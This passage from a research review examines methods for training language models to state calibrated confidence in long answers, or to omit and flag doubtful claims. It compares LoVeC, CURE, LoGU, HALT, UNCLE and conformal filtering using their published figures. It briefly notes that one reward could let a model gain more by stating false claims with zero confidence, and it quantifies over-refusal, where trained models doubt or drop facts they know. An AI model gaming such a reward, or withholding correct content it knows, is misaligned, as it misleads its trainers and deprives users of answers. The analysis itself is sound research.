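The ECE figures for factuality training are less informative than they look. In the simulated tests, Band and colleagues assigned 100% confidence to every answer without a confidence statement, so the ECE is the share of wrong answers. A model that ended every TriviaQA paragraph with "I'm about 63% sure" would have had an ECE near zero. The better evidence is that the second training step lowered ECE on every test, and that on TriviaQA the confidences covered a wide range and stayed close to actual accuracy throughout. Band and colleagues report no AUROC, so the model's discrimination is hard to compare with that of other methods.

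The trained model also did about as well on TriviaQA as the procedure it learned from, without repeated sampling or a larger model. That procedure, in which Claude merged eight fresh paragraphs for each test question, had an accuracy of 63.7% and an ECE of 0.112.

Calibration was much worse on the scientific questions. On BioASQ, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.34. The model was almost certainly overconfident, because underconfidence would have required an average stated confidence of about 5%.

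The results with human readers are encouraging, but the readers were carefully selected and instructed. Band and colleagues tested 117 crowdworkers, retested the 32 who passed for about an hour, and kept the best 15. They later excluded five whose judgments no longer agreed well with Claude's. They told the readers to take the paragraphs literally and ignore prior knowledge. Even so, the correlation between the readers' confidence and Claude's was only 0.63 for the fully trained model, compared with 0.89 between different crowdworkers on a small sample.

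### What the paragraphs look like

One of the Jeopardy questions is about what Hiram Percy Maxim, inventor of the car muffler, invented for guns. The factuality-trained model answers that he invented the Maxim machine gun. The calibrated model gives a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to the silencer and 25% to the machine gun. The silencer is correct, so the calibrated model's paragraph includes a right answer that is missing from the other model's. The accuracy figures don't reflect this because they count only the most likely answer.

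The same habit can weaken an answer that was already right. When asked which gene mutates most often in Tay-Sachs disease, the factuality-trained model correctly names HEXA, while the calibrated model gives HEXA 70% and GAA 30%. When asked which book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples, the calibrated model gives *Treasure Island* 75% and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%. The preference for lists that add up to 100% may explain some of these unlikely alternatives.

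Testing single answers can't show whether a model's confidence is right throughout a paragraph. Band and colleagues therefore asked the models for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia articles, a task the models weren't trained on. Claude split the biographies into atomic claims, removed subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It converted confidence phrases to numbers using a table from a 1990 study of how people interpret such phrases, in which "likely" means 75% and "possible" means 30%.

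| Training | Claims that were right | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 39.9% | 0.601 |
| Summary distillation | 44.5% | 0.301 |
| Both steps | 46.8% | 0.266 |

A model with an ECE of 0.27 can still make many confident errors. In a biography of Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula One cars, the fully trained model assigns 75% confidence to the claim that he was a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. It assigns 90% to the claim that he won several design awards, including "the prestigious Loeb Award". The award claim is false, yet a reader who trusted the numbers would believe it more readily than the claim about his career.

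On TriviaQA, summary distillation gave fewer right answers than factuality training, but in biographies a larger share of its claims were right. Band and colleagues attribute this surprising gain to vaguer claims, which still count as correct if they are objective and true. For example, the factuality-trained model writes that Byrne joined Williams in 1981 and left for Ferrari in 1994, while the calibrated model gives a 50% chance that he designed cars for several teams, including Williams and Benetton, and mentions no dates.

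This measure gives the same credit for correctly saying that the museum opened in the twentieth century as for giving its exact opening date. The rise from 39.9% to 46.8% therefore doesn't show that the biographies contain more useful facts, and some of the improvement may come from leaving out detail.

### A score after every sentence

Confidence phrases are easy to read but hard for a program to process. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A program can then delete or highlight every sentence below a chosen score. However, each score covers a whole sentence, even if the sentence makes several claims.

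The training data come from WildHallu, a collection of 7,919 people, places and other subjects that users had raised with chatbots. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with search results and rates its accuracy from 0 to 10, so a partly true sentence can get a 6. In the reinforcement learning version, the reward for a sentence depends on

f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

where f is the accuracy rating and c the stated confidence, both divided by 10. For a given sentence, the expression is highest when c equals f.

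A second version uses preference training, which shows the model two paragraphs with the same sentences but different scores. It trains the model to favour the paragraph with the fact-checker's ratings over the one with random wrong scores.

In principle, the reinforcement learning version has the weakness that Damani and colleagues found in log scores. It can reward a sentence that is certainly false more than one that is probably true. Under Zhang and colleagues' published reward code, a certainly false sentence with a score of 0 earns 31.6 points. A sentence with a score of 6 and a 60% chance of being entirely true, and otherwise entirely false, earns about 28.0 on average. The bonus for being true is at most 1.5 points, too small to close the gap.

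The trained model didn't exploit this. Its paragraphs averaged 131 words with an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 134 words and 0.72 before training. Zhang and colleagues inspected 100 samples from each version and found no systematic repetition or copying. A KL penalty may have helped.

The table gives results for paragraphs that Llama-3-8B wrote itself. Bios contains biographies, and PopQA covers people, cities, films and other subjects. The calibration error is a version of ECE that allows for partly true sentences. The rank correlation measures how well the scores rank sentences by accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. LUQ, the sampling method, generates more paragraphs and checks whether they support the original.

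| Method | WildHallu: calibration error | Rank correlation | Bios: calibration error | Rank correlation | PopQA: calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 | 0.237 | 0.05 |
| Sampling (LUQ) | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 | 0.232 | 0.63 |
| Supervised finetuning | 0.151 | 0.59 | 0.261 | 0.59 | 0.278 | 0.53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.082 | 0.63 | 0.111 | 0.69 | 0.051 | 0.63 |
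| Preference training | 0.054 | 0.62 | 0.061 | 0.67 | 0.040 | 0.63 |

The untrained model shows why calibration isn't enough. Its calibration error on WildHallu was lower than after reinforcement learning, although Zhang and colleagues state that their methods beat every baseline on every measure. But its scores barely distinguished accurate sentences from inaccurate ones, and this is mainly what training fixed.

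The better ranking can't simply be due to the trained model writing sentences that are easier to judge. When Zhang and colleagues had the models score fixed paragraphs written by the untrained model, the rank correlation on WildHallu was still 0.57 after reinforcement learning and 0.60 after preference training.

Stated scores ranked sentences about as well as repeated sampling did and took roughly a twentieth of the time. Averaging the two signals raised the rank correlation on Bios from 0.67 to 0.73, so sampling picks up some uncertainty that the preference-trained model's stated scores miss. Averaging also raised the calibration error from 0.06 to 0.18.

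On short TriviaQA answers, which allow a comparison with the methods in earlier sections, AUROC was 0.69 after reinforcement learning, 0.71 after preference training and 0.73 with repeated sampling. With confidence scores of this quality, readers can keep correct answers that a refusal threshold would discard, but they can't reliably identify which answers to trust.

Two sample paragraphs from the preference-trained model illustrate this. The first, on the neurological disorder stiff person syndrome, gives a confidence of only 2 out of 10 to the false claim that doctors usually treat the disease with antibiotics. The second, on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a US court case about expert evidence, gives 8 to the false claim that a panel of scientific advisers now evaluates such evidence. Three sentences later, it gives 10 to the correct statement that the trial judge acts as gatekeeper.

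Zhang and colleagues excluded Band and colleagues' method from their comparison because its phrases are hard to score automatically. The two approaches differ in their data, models and measures, so the published figures don't show which is better.

### Training claims and confidence separately

In CURE, the method Liu and Wang (2026) present in *Think Through Uncertainty*, the model first reasons about what it knows, then lists atomic claims with a confidence for each. Another prompt turns the list into readable text.

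Some researchers argue that a single reward for accuracy and calibration works badly in long answers. Reinforcement learning compares several responses to the same request, but each response makes different claims. Differences in reward then mostly reflect which claims the model happened to make, and the signal about calibration gets lost. As accuracy improves, the easiest way to raise the reward is to state high confidence in everything.

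CURE therefore trains confidence first. A larger model corrects the confidences in a list of claims, and preference training favours the corrected list over the original. The claims stay the same, so only the confidences and the reasoning behind them differ. Reinforcement learning then improves the claims, while the words and numbers that express confidence get no reward or penalty. The reward is

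Σ (z − 0.6)

where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. This is the threshold reward for refusal from earlier, applied to single claims, so the model does best to leave out any claim with less than a 60% chance of being true. CURE thus trains a model to withhold doubtful claims before the reader sees any confidence, and a developer can then remove more of them with a second threshold.

The results for biographies separate the effect of each stage:

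| Stage | Claims that were right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Finetuning on the format | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| Reinforcement learning for relevant, checkable claims | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Training the confidence | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Training the claims | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points overall, but calibration and discrimination were slightly worse than in the base model. The largest gain came when Liu and Wang trained the model's confidence, even though the claims in each training pair were identical. The model may have begun to avoid doubtful claims once it reasoned about them more carefully.

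On FactBench, a set of varied requests for information, AUROC did improve, from 0.541 to 0.667, and ECE fell from 0.162 to 0.136. Discrimination seems harder on biographies, which contain many obscure facts.

As with Band and colleagues' biographies, the share of correct claims doesn't measure how much useful content the model left out. Liu and Wang checked this on FactRBench, which lists the facts a good answer should include. They report that the model's coverage of these facts remained competitive with the base model's.

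The argument against a combined reward probably doesn't apply to every design. Zhang and colleagues trained sentences and scores together, and both calibration and ranking improved. However, their reward gave accuracy very little weight, so it created less incentive to improve accuracy in ways that hurt calibration.

### Do the findings hold for stronger models?

None of these experiments trained a frontier model. Band and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues used two with 8 and 9 billion, and Liu and Wang took their first training examples from a model with 8 billion. We don't know how much such training would add to a far more capable model.

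Band and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without training it. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, it got 78.0% right, with a reader ECE of 0.220. Asking it to express uncertainty with probabilities lowered the ECE only to 0.212. When the prompt included eight merged paragraphs that GPT-4 had helped to produce by repeated sampling, the ECE fell to 0.119, close to the trained Llama's 0.108, and 80.4% of the answers were right. A strong model may therefore learn much of the behaviour from a few examples.

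In biographies, asking for probabilities worked better. GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.282 to 0.210, lower than the trained Llama's 0.266, and the share of correct claims rose from 71.8% to 76.0%.

Even in recent models, stated confidence can depend on how the prompt is worded. Meyer and colleagues, who also asked for confidence in individual biographical claims, found that switching between equivalent prompts could shift a model's stated confidence enough to change decisions based on a threshold. A developer who keeps only claims with at least 70% confidence may therefore keep different ones after rewording the instructions.

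## What is kept when doubtful claims are flagged or left out?

If a model gives a confidence level for each claim, a reader or developer still has to decide which claims to trust. Trainers can instead teach the model to decide this itself as it writes, either by admitting that it doesn't know a detail or by leaving the detail out. Either way, the reader gets a partial answer instead of a refusal, but loses any correct claims that the model withholds along with the incorrect ones.

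### Replacing false claims with admissions of ignorance

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to say when they are unsure of particular details. The model first writes an ordinary answer to a request such as "Tell me a bio of" some person. GPT-4o, a larger model, splits the answer into atomic claims and checks each one against passages from Wikipedia or a web search. It rewrites false claims as statements of doubt, so "The museum opened in 1987" would become "I am not sure when the museum opened". It then joins the claims into a fluent text, and the researchers finetune the original model on the resulting texts.

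The rewritten claim no longer mentions 1987 or any other year. For details such as dates and places, the method therefore amounts to refusing one claim at a time, and a quiz-writer who could have used a 60% guess doesn't get one. Other rewritten claims keep their content, as in "It is unclear whether Chief Jones is a respected figure". This tells the reader what the original claim was, but not how likely it is to be true.

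Yang and colleagues limit doubts to 20% of the claims in a training text, because rewriting every false claim as a doubt would fill some answers with doubts. They rewrite a random selection of the false claims and drop the rest. Mistral's original biographies averaged 17.7 true claims and 27.9 false ones. A training text made from such a biography would express doubt about four or five of the false claims and leave out more than 20 without mentioning them.

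A second stage uses preference training to teach the model when to express doubt. Each answer has three versions: the corrected text, the original, and a deliberately bad text that keeps false claims and expresses doubt about true ones. The model learns to prefer the corrected text to the original and the original to the bad one.

An answer about Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's novels, illustrates both stages. The untrained model gave his birth year correctly. After finetuning, the model said it wasn't sure when he was born. After preference training, it gave the right year but added that it wasn't sure exactly when this happened. It also wrote that the identity of his parents "remains uncertain", as if nobody knew. The rewriting instructions encourage this confusion by suggesting phrases such as "There is no information about".

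### How many correct claims does each avoided error cost?

Yang and colleagues report the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Mistral. For Llama, the number of correct claims is calculated from the number of errors and the share of claims that were correct. The table below uses Bios and WildHallu, two of the sets from the LoVeC tests, and LongFact, which has questions on 38 topics. The last column shows the effect of refusing every request, which loses all the correct claims and avoids all the errors.

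| Model and test | Correct claims | Errors | Correct claims lost per error avoided | The same, if the model refused every request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Bios | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.55 → 2.09 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Mistral, WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.3 → 3.5 | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Llama, Bios | 22.0 → 12.1 | 20.4 → 4.8 | 0.64 | 1.1 |
| Llama, LongFact | 43.9 → 25.4 | 7.5 → 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
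| Llama, WildHallu | 18.1 → 16.5 | 6.2 → 2.7 | 0.47 | 2.9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that their training preserves the total information content. Mistral's LongFact answers stayed about the same length, but the researchers' totals count each admission of ignorance as a claim, and the trained model made 5.4 such admissions per LongFact answer. Mistral also lost 23% of its correct claims on LongFact and 31% in biographies, while Llama lost more than 40% on both tests. The conclusion fits the WildHallu results much better, since both models lost only about 9% of their correct claims there.

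In biographies, Mistral lost one correct claim for every four errors it avoided, which most readers would accept. On LongFact, it lost 2.7 correct claims for each error avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a correct claim does good. The quiz-writer, who weighs the harm and the good equally, would be better off with the untrained model there, while the plaque-buyer, who gives an error nine times the weight of a correct claim, would prefer the trained one.

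Removing errors loses more correct claims on LongFact, mainly because 86% of Mistral's claims were already correct. When errors are this rare, a model that can't identify them precisely removes many correct claims for each error.

We can also compare these losses with those from an ordinary refusal threshold. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.71. Applying their formulas to the reductions in errors above gives these losses:

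| Test | Correct claims lost by Mistral | Simulated loss | Correct claims lost by Llama | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bios | 31% | 49% | 45% | 49% |
| LongFact | 23% | 24% | 42% | 38% |
| WildHallu | 9% | 27% | 9% | 26% |

The trained models did much better than the simulated threshold on WildHallu, and Mistral also did better on biographies. The other results were close to what the threshold would give. Part of the WildHallu result may come from longer answers, because Mistral's answers there grew by about a quarter and the extra text could have added correct claims.

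The results were good on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that the models weren't trained on. Llama's errors fell from 3.9 to 2.0 per answer, while its correct claims stayed at about 14. Mistral made 2.4 fewer errors but lost 1.6 correct claims.

After training, Mistral's biographies had about 27 fewer definite claims but contained only 6.3 expressions of doubt, so most of the missing claims were left out rather than flagged as doubtful.

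### Are the doubts in the right place?

Yang and colleagues use a metric called "uncertain accuracy", the share of expressed doubts that are justified. To estimate it, they turn each doubt into a short question, such as "When was the company founded?", and ask the model. If the model answers incorrectly, the doubt counts as justified. They exclude vague doubts, such as uncertainty about someone's "early life".

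| Test | Mistral, told to express doubt | Mistral, trained | Llama, told to express doubt | Llama, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bios | 76.6% | 80.7% | 65.4% | 70.9% |
| LongFact | 29.9% | 54.6% | 30.4% | 47.5% |
| WildHallu | 48.6% | 61.8% | 45.8% | 52.8% |

On LongFact, about half of the claims that the trained models doubted were facts they stated correctly when asked directly, which is over-refusal at the level of single claims. Still, 54.6% of Mistral's doubts on LongFact were justified, far more than if they had been placed at random, since only 14% of its original claims were wrong. In biographies, 80.7% of its doubts were justified, but this is less impressive because 61% of the original claims there were wrong.

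One short question also gives only a rough test of what a model knows. If a model gives the right year in six samples out of ten, luck largely determines whether its doubt counts as justified.

Preference training made the models' doubts more specific. Models that had only been told to express doubt often wrote that they had no detailed information about someone's early life, but they could still give a false birth date in the next sentence. After training, dates accounted for 26% of Mistral's doubts in biographies and 39% of Llama's.

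The training texts work best when they are made from the model's own answers. Finetuning Llama on texts made from Mistral's answers lowered the share of correct claims in its biographies from 51.9% to 46.8%, while finetuning it on texts made from its own answers raised the share to 58.5%. Preference training removed most of this difference, raising the shares to 69.2% with Mistral's texts and 71.4% with Llama's own.

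Yang and colleagues also asked three computer science graduates to rate the helpfulness and fluency of answers to 100 requests. The raters found the trained model most helpful when doubts made up 20% of its training texts, though slightly less fluent than the original model. Both ratings fell noticeably at 60%. However, the raters saw every claim highlighted as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and had instructions to base helpfulness on the balance of the three. Ordinary readers don't know which claims are false, so these ratings can't show whether the doubts would help them.

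### Stopping where the model becomes unsure

In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) train a model to leave out doubtful content. They start with a pretrained model and show it four example answers so that it writes in the right format. Another model splits the pretrained model's answer into fragments, each a factual claim or a step of a solution. A large model, Llama3-405B, checks the fragments against a reference answer or a Wikipedia article.

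The next step depends on whether the fragments are independent. In a biography they are, so the trainer removes only the false claims, and adds "Unsure from here" only if that leaves no claims. In a mathematical solution, later steps depend on earlier ones, so the trainer replaces the first wrong step and everything after it with "Unsure from here".

One example is a problem about what fraction of a rectangle a triangle fills when both have a base of 8 and a height of 5. If the model correctly calculates the areas as 20 and 40 but gets the fraction wrong, the training text ends with the two areas and "Unsure from here". The user gets most of the work but not the answer. When doubtful claims are left out of a biography, however, the user sees no sign that anything is missing.

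The trainer controls how cautious the model becomes by sampling five answers to each request, ranking them by the share of correct fragments, and choosing which one to build the training text from. A text built from a less accurate answer keeps only the fragments that answer got right, and finetuning on such texts makes the model more cautious. For Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the most cautious setting produced a training text with one fact, the date of his death, while the least cautious produced one with four facts.

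Judged against human annotators' labels, the evaluator misjudged an average of 0.27 of the 9.6 claims in a biography and 1.14 of the 7.9 lines in a program.

### What the rise from 51% to 87% costs

In their main experiment, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained one Llama3-70B model on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and programming, using the most cautious setting. Correctness, the share of the model's fragments that were right, averaged 87%, compared with 51% with standard finetuning.

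Completeness is the number of correct fragments divided by the number needed for a full answer. Franzmeyer and colleagues report completeness as 53% of the level for standard finetuning in their abstract, but as 25% on average in their results. The two figures agree if standard finetuning's completeness was about 47%, since 53% of 47% is about 25%. This is plausible, because a full-length answer that is about half right covers about half of what is needed. The 51% completeness given in their introduction is close to the relative figure, but it can't be the absolute one if the average is 25%.

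For every 100 fragments needed, these percentages imply roughly the following:

| | Standard finetuning | Cautious HALT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fragments | 47 | 25 |
| Wrong fragments | 45 | 4 |
| Needed fragments not correctly given | 53 | 75 |

HALT avoided about 41 errors and lost 22 correct fragments, or about one correct fragment lost for every two errors avoided. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from averages over four very different domains, as if all the answers came from a single set.

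### Partial answers compared with whole-answer refusal

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained models with IDK, a method that Cheng and colleagues published in 2024. It teaches a model to either answer a question completely or refuse it completely. The comparison uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, which is high only if both are high.

They calculate completeness in two ways. One divides by the number of fragments in a full answer. The other divides by the number that the pretrained model got right in its own attempt, so omitting what the model didn't know doesn't lower the score. The table shows the F1 score for each version with Llama3-70B.

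| Domain | Full answer: standard | IDK | HALT | Within the model's ability: standard | IDK | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Medical questions | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Programming | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

HALT beat IDK in every domain on both measures. Across the four models that Franzmeyer and colleagues tested, HALT had the higher full-answer score in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was Gemma2-9B on biographies, where HALT scored 0.09 and IDK 0.13. This is good evidence that partial answers keep content that is lost when a model refuses the whole answer, especially in programming, where a refusal also withholds the correct lines.

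HALT compares less favourably with standard finetuning, scoring higher on the full-answer measure in only eight of the 16 cases. It did much better when completeness was judged relative to the model's own ability, but a user who needs a full answer is also worse off when the model omits what it doesn't know. The cautious combined model's averages on the full-answer measure give an F1 score of about 0.39, compared with 0.49 for standard finetuning. Its higher correctness didn't make up for the lost content on this measure, which gives no extra weight to serious errors.

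A control method removed fragments from the end of each training answer until the average length matched HALT's. On medical questions with Llama3-70B, it scored 0.82 and HALT scored 0.81, so identifying the model's errors made no clear difference there.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also had another AI model choose between answers from HALT and from the base Llama3-70B. Excluding ties, the judging model chose HALT's answer 66% of the time for biographies, but only 42% to 45% of the time in the other three domains. This may be because an unfinished program or calculation is less useful than a short biography.

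### Marking uncertain steps and keeping them

A variant called Add-On HALT avoids some of the loss. Its training texts keep the first wrong fragment and everything after it, marked "Uncertain". A user can then check a doubtful calculation or repair a doubtful line of code. Franzmeyer and colleagues left biographies out of this test because a model could add any number of uncertain claims to them.

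They trained Llama3-70B at the middle setting. When they removed the marked fragments from its answers, correctness improved about as much as with ordinary HALT. When they kept the fragments and ignored the marks, completeness was similar to that of standard finetuning. The same answer can therefore serve both a cautious user, who skips the marked fragments, and a user who wants a complete attempt.

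This is closer to a graded answer than anything else in LoGU or HALT, but it has only two levels of confidence, so a marked step could be almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong. Every step after the first doubtful one is also marked, which is reasonable for a calculation but less so for a program whose later functions may still work.

### When the request specifies the facts

When a request is open-ended, a model can avoid errors by leaving out difficult details. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to LoGU, introduces a benchmark that limits this by naming the facts each answer must cover. For the film *V for Vendetta*, these include its length, original language, production designer and producer. The benchmark has about 4,000 such requests about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases.

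Yang and colleagues test whether a model knows a fact by asking a separate short question about it five times. They count the fact as known if any of the five answers is right. They then check whether the model's paragraph states the fact correctly, gets it wrong or expresses doubt about it.

Researchers told ten models from 2022 to 2024 to express uncertainty wherever they were unsure. In the paragraphs they wrote, the models stated between 79% and 96% of known facts correctly, but expressed doubt about at most 6.0% of unknown ones. GPT-4 had that highest rate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 1.0%. The instruction alone therefore rarely led these models to flag facts they did not know.

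LoGU-style training changed this considerably. Llama3-8B expressed doubt about 40.7% of the unknown facts, up from 1.1%. But the share of known facts that it stated correctly fell from 81.6% to 57.6%. The reported percentages imply these results per 100 requested facts:

| Model | Correct | Wrong or missing | Doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, told to express doubt | 57 | 42 | 1 |
| Llama3-8B, after LoGU-style training | 38 | 36 | 26 |
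| Mistral-7B, told to express doubt | 52 | 46 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B, after LoGU-style training | 39 | 34 | 27 |

Llama lost 19 correct statements, while the number of wrong or missing facts fell by only 6. Mistral lost about 13 correct statements and avoided about 12 wrong or missing facts, roughly the same as flagging facts as doubtful at random. These results are much worse than on LoGU's own tests.

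The scoring explains some of the difference. The benchmark counts a requested fact as wrong if the paragraph never mentions it, and LoGU trains models to leave details out. The number of false statements may therefore have fallen by more than the table suggests. But an omission is still a failure when the reader asked for the fact. The improvement on open requests probably comes partly from avoiding difficult details. That suits a reader who wants an overview of the museum, but it doesn't help the plaque-buyer, who needs the opening date.

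The benchmark's definition of a known fact is also generous. Suppose the museum really opened in 1989, the year the model gives in 30% of its samples. The chance that at least one of five answers is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, so the benchmark would usually classify the date as known. It would then count "I'm not sure when it opened" as a mistake, even though the model's most likely answer, 1987, is wrong.

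Refusal training on short questions carried over poorly to paragraphs, where Llama expressed doubt about only 13.4% of the unknown facts. Training on paragraphs carried over much better to short questions, where Llama declined or expressed doubt about 71.3% of the unknown facts. However, it also answered fewer of the known ones correctly, 61.0% instead of 89.2%.

### Setting the cut-off after training

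HALT needs a separately trained model for each level of caution. With CURE, a developer can change the level after training by setting a minimum confidence. The system discards every claim below that minimum, and a final prompt turns the remaining claims into text that shows the confidence of each.

Liu and Wang also varied how much the training reward subtracts for each claim. The best trade-off between accuracy and coverage came at 0.6, the value in their main experiments. At 1.0, a true claim scores 0 and a false one scores −1, so making any claim the model isn't sure of lowers the expected reward, and coverage fell. Raising the cut-off after training removes more claims and improves accuracy, but it can't restore claims the model has learned not to make.

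A confidence cut-off is useful only if confidence varies between claims. When Liu and Wang trained accuracy and confidence with a single reward, about 95% of the stated confidences were above 0.9, so most cut-offs would have removed very little. Training the two separately made confidence better at distinguishing correct claims from incorrect ones, but the AUROC on FactBench was only 0.661 for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and about the same for the 8-billion-parameter model. With an AUROC this low, a strict cut-off still discards many correct claims.

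Conformal methods choose the cut-off to guarantee that the error rate stays below a set limit, but they too can only remove claims that the confidence scores mark as doubtful. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making doubtful claims less specific instead of removing them. For example, a model that is unsure whether a museum opened in 1987 can still say that it opened in the late 1980s.

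## When can a less specific answer replace a hedge?

In the museum example, "1987" matched six of the model's ten samples and "the late 1980s" matched nine. The model can state the range without a hedge and with less risk of error, but the reader loses the exact year. Whether the range is the better answer depends on how much the reader needs that detail.

### Answers at several levels of detail

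Most tests of factual knowledge accept only one level of detail, so they mark the correct year as wrong if the reference answer is a full date. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduces GRANOLA-EQ, a test that accepts several levels. Each of its 12,452 questions has a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. For the question of who wrote *The Adding Machine*, the list is "Elmer Rice", "an American playwright" and "a playwright".

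An answer is accurate if it matches anything on the list. Its informativeness is

exp(−λ(i − 1))

where i is its position on the list and λ controls how quickly the score falls as detail is lost. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero. If "1987" comes first on the museum's list and "the late 1980s" second, their average scores are 0.6 and 0.9e^(−λ). The range is better when λ is below about 0.41, which means that it must be worth at least two-thirds as much as the exact year.

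Yona and colleagues also propose a way to produce such answers, called decoding with response aggregation (DRAG). The model answers a question several times, and a second prompt is used to extract what the answers have in common. For example, ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for a professor named Mark Bils, all in 1958. The year was right, so an aggregated answer of "1958" would be too.

The table gives approximate results per 100 questions for PaLM 2-M, a Google model from 2023. The number of exact answers is the remainder after subtracting the other published figures.

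| Method | Right and exact | Right but less specific | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Prompt that allows "I don't know" | 39 | 5 | 36 | 20 |
| DRAG | 37 | 20 | 36 | 7 |

DRAG avoided about as many errors as refusal did, and gave 57 right answers compared with 44 for refusal. The whole gain came from less specific answers, since the number of exact answers fell slightly.

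Some less specific answers may be guesses. For rare subjects, accuracy fell steeply when only exact answers counted, but it fell much less when correct answers at any level of detail counted. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have learned rough facts about obscure people, but they concede that a model could guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name.

### Training a model to choose the level

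DRAG needs several samples for every question. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) finetuned four models to choose the level of detail in a single attempt. The training questions were mainly about when and where well-known people were born and died. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the training answer was the most specific value that at least 16 samples supported. If the museum samples kept the same proportions, 12 of 20 would support 1987 and 18 would support the 1980s, so the model would learn to answer "the 1980s". If no value reached 16, it would learn to answer "I don't know".

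Their score subtracts a full point for an error. A right answer earns a share of a point that depends on how far it narrows down the date:

log(1,000 / width in years) / log(1,000 × 365)

A thousand-year range earns nothing and an exact day earns 1. If the museum samples reflect the true chances, the scores are:

| Reply | Chance of being right | Score if right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
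| "1987" | 60% | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| "The 1980s" | 90% | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 |

The two dates earn the same average before the penalty, about 0.32, so the decade wins only because it is wrong less often.

The next table shows the models' average scores for dates. For "best single level", Ellinger and Groh chose one level for each model after seeing the test results, then rounded the original model's more exact dates to that level. It was the century for the smallest model and the year for the others.

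| Model | Original | DRAG | Finetuned | Best single level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Before finetuning, three of the four models scored worse than a model that refused every question, and all four scored above zero afterward. But for Gemma, the largest, shortening every date to just the year worked better than finetuning. Results for places were also mixed.

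Training a model to give less specific answers can bring back errors that refusal had avoided. On new kinds of question, such as who wrote a book, this training raised Gemma's accuracy from 25% to 36%. But under a rule that ranks a right answer above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer, the original model won 47% of the comparisons and the finetuned one 14%. In 916 of the original's 1,103 wins, it had refused and the finetuned model had answered wrongly.

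### How conformal prediction chooses a cut-off

The threshold of 16 samples out of 20 does not guarantee any particular accuracy. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold that does. A developer uses held-out data with known answers to set the threshold so that the error rate on new data of the same kind stays below a chosen level.

Suppose a model scores its confidence in each claim it makes, and a developer has nine texts whose claims people have checked. For each text, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim, which may be 0.4 for one text and 0.8 for another. The developer then uses the highest of the nine cut-offs. If a tenth text comes from the same source, each of the ten is equally likely to need the highest cut-off, so there is a nine in ten chance that every claim left in the new text is true.

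With n checked texts and a permitted error rate of α, the general rule is to sort the cut-offs from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 50 texts and an error rate of 20%, that is the 41st.

The argument holds only if the old and new texts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The guarantee also applies only on average, so a system with an error rate of 20% could be wrong about 5% of politicians and 60% of medieval saints.

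### How much text survives

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies this idea to GPT-4 and treats an answer as standing for every more specific statement that would make it true. If someone asks where Abraham Lincoln was born, "Kentucky" stands for the set of all places in Kentucky. The answer is correct if that set contains the farm where he was born, so a method that guarantees the set contains the truth also guarantees a correct answer.

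In practice, their system makes a text less specific only by deleting claims. GPT-4 splits its answer into claims and counts how many of five further samples repeat each one. The system removes claims whose counts fall below the conformal cut-off, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new text. An answer counts as correct only if every remaining claim is right.

| Task | Correct before | Correct after | Claims removed |
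|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
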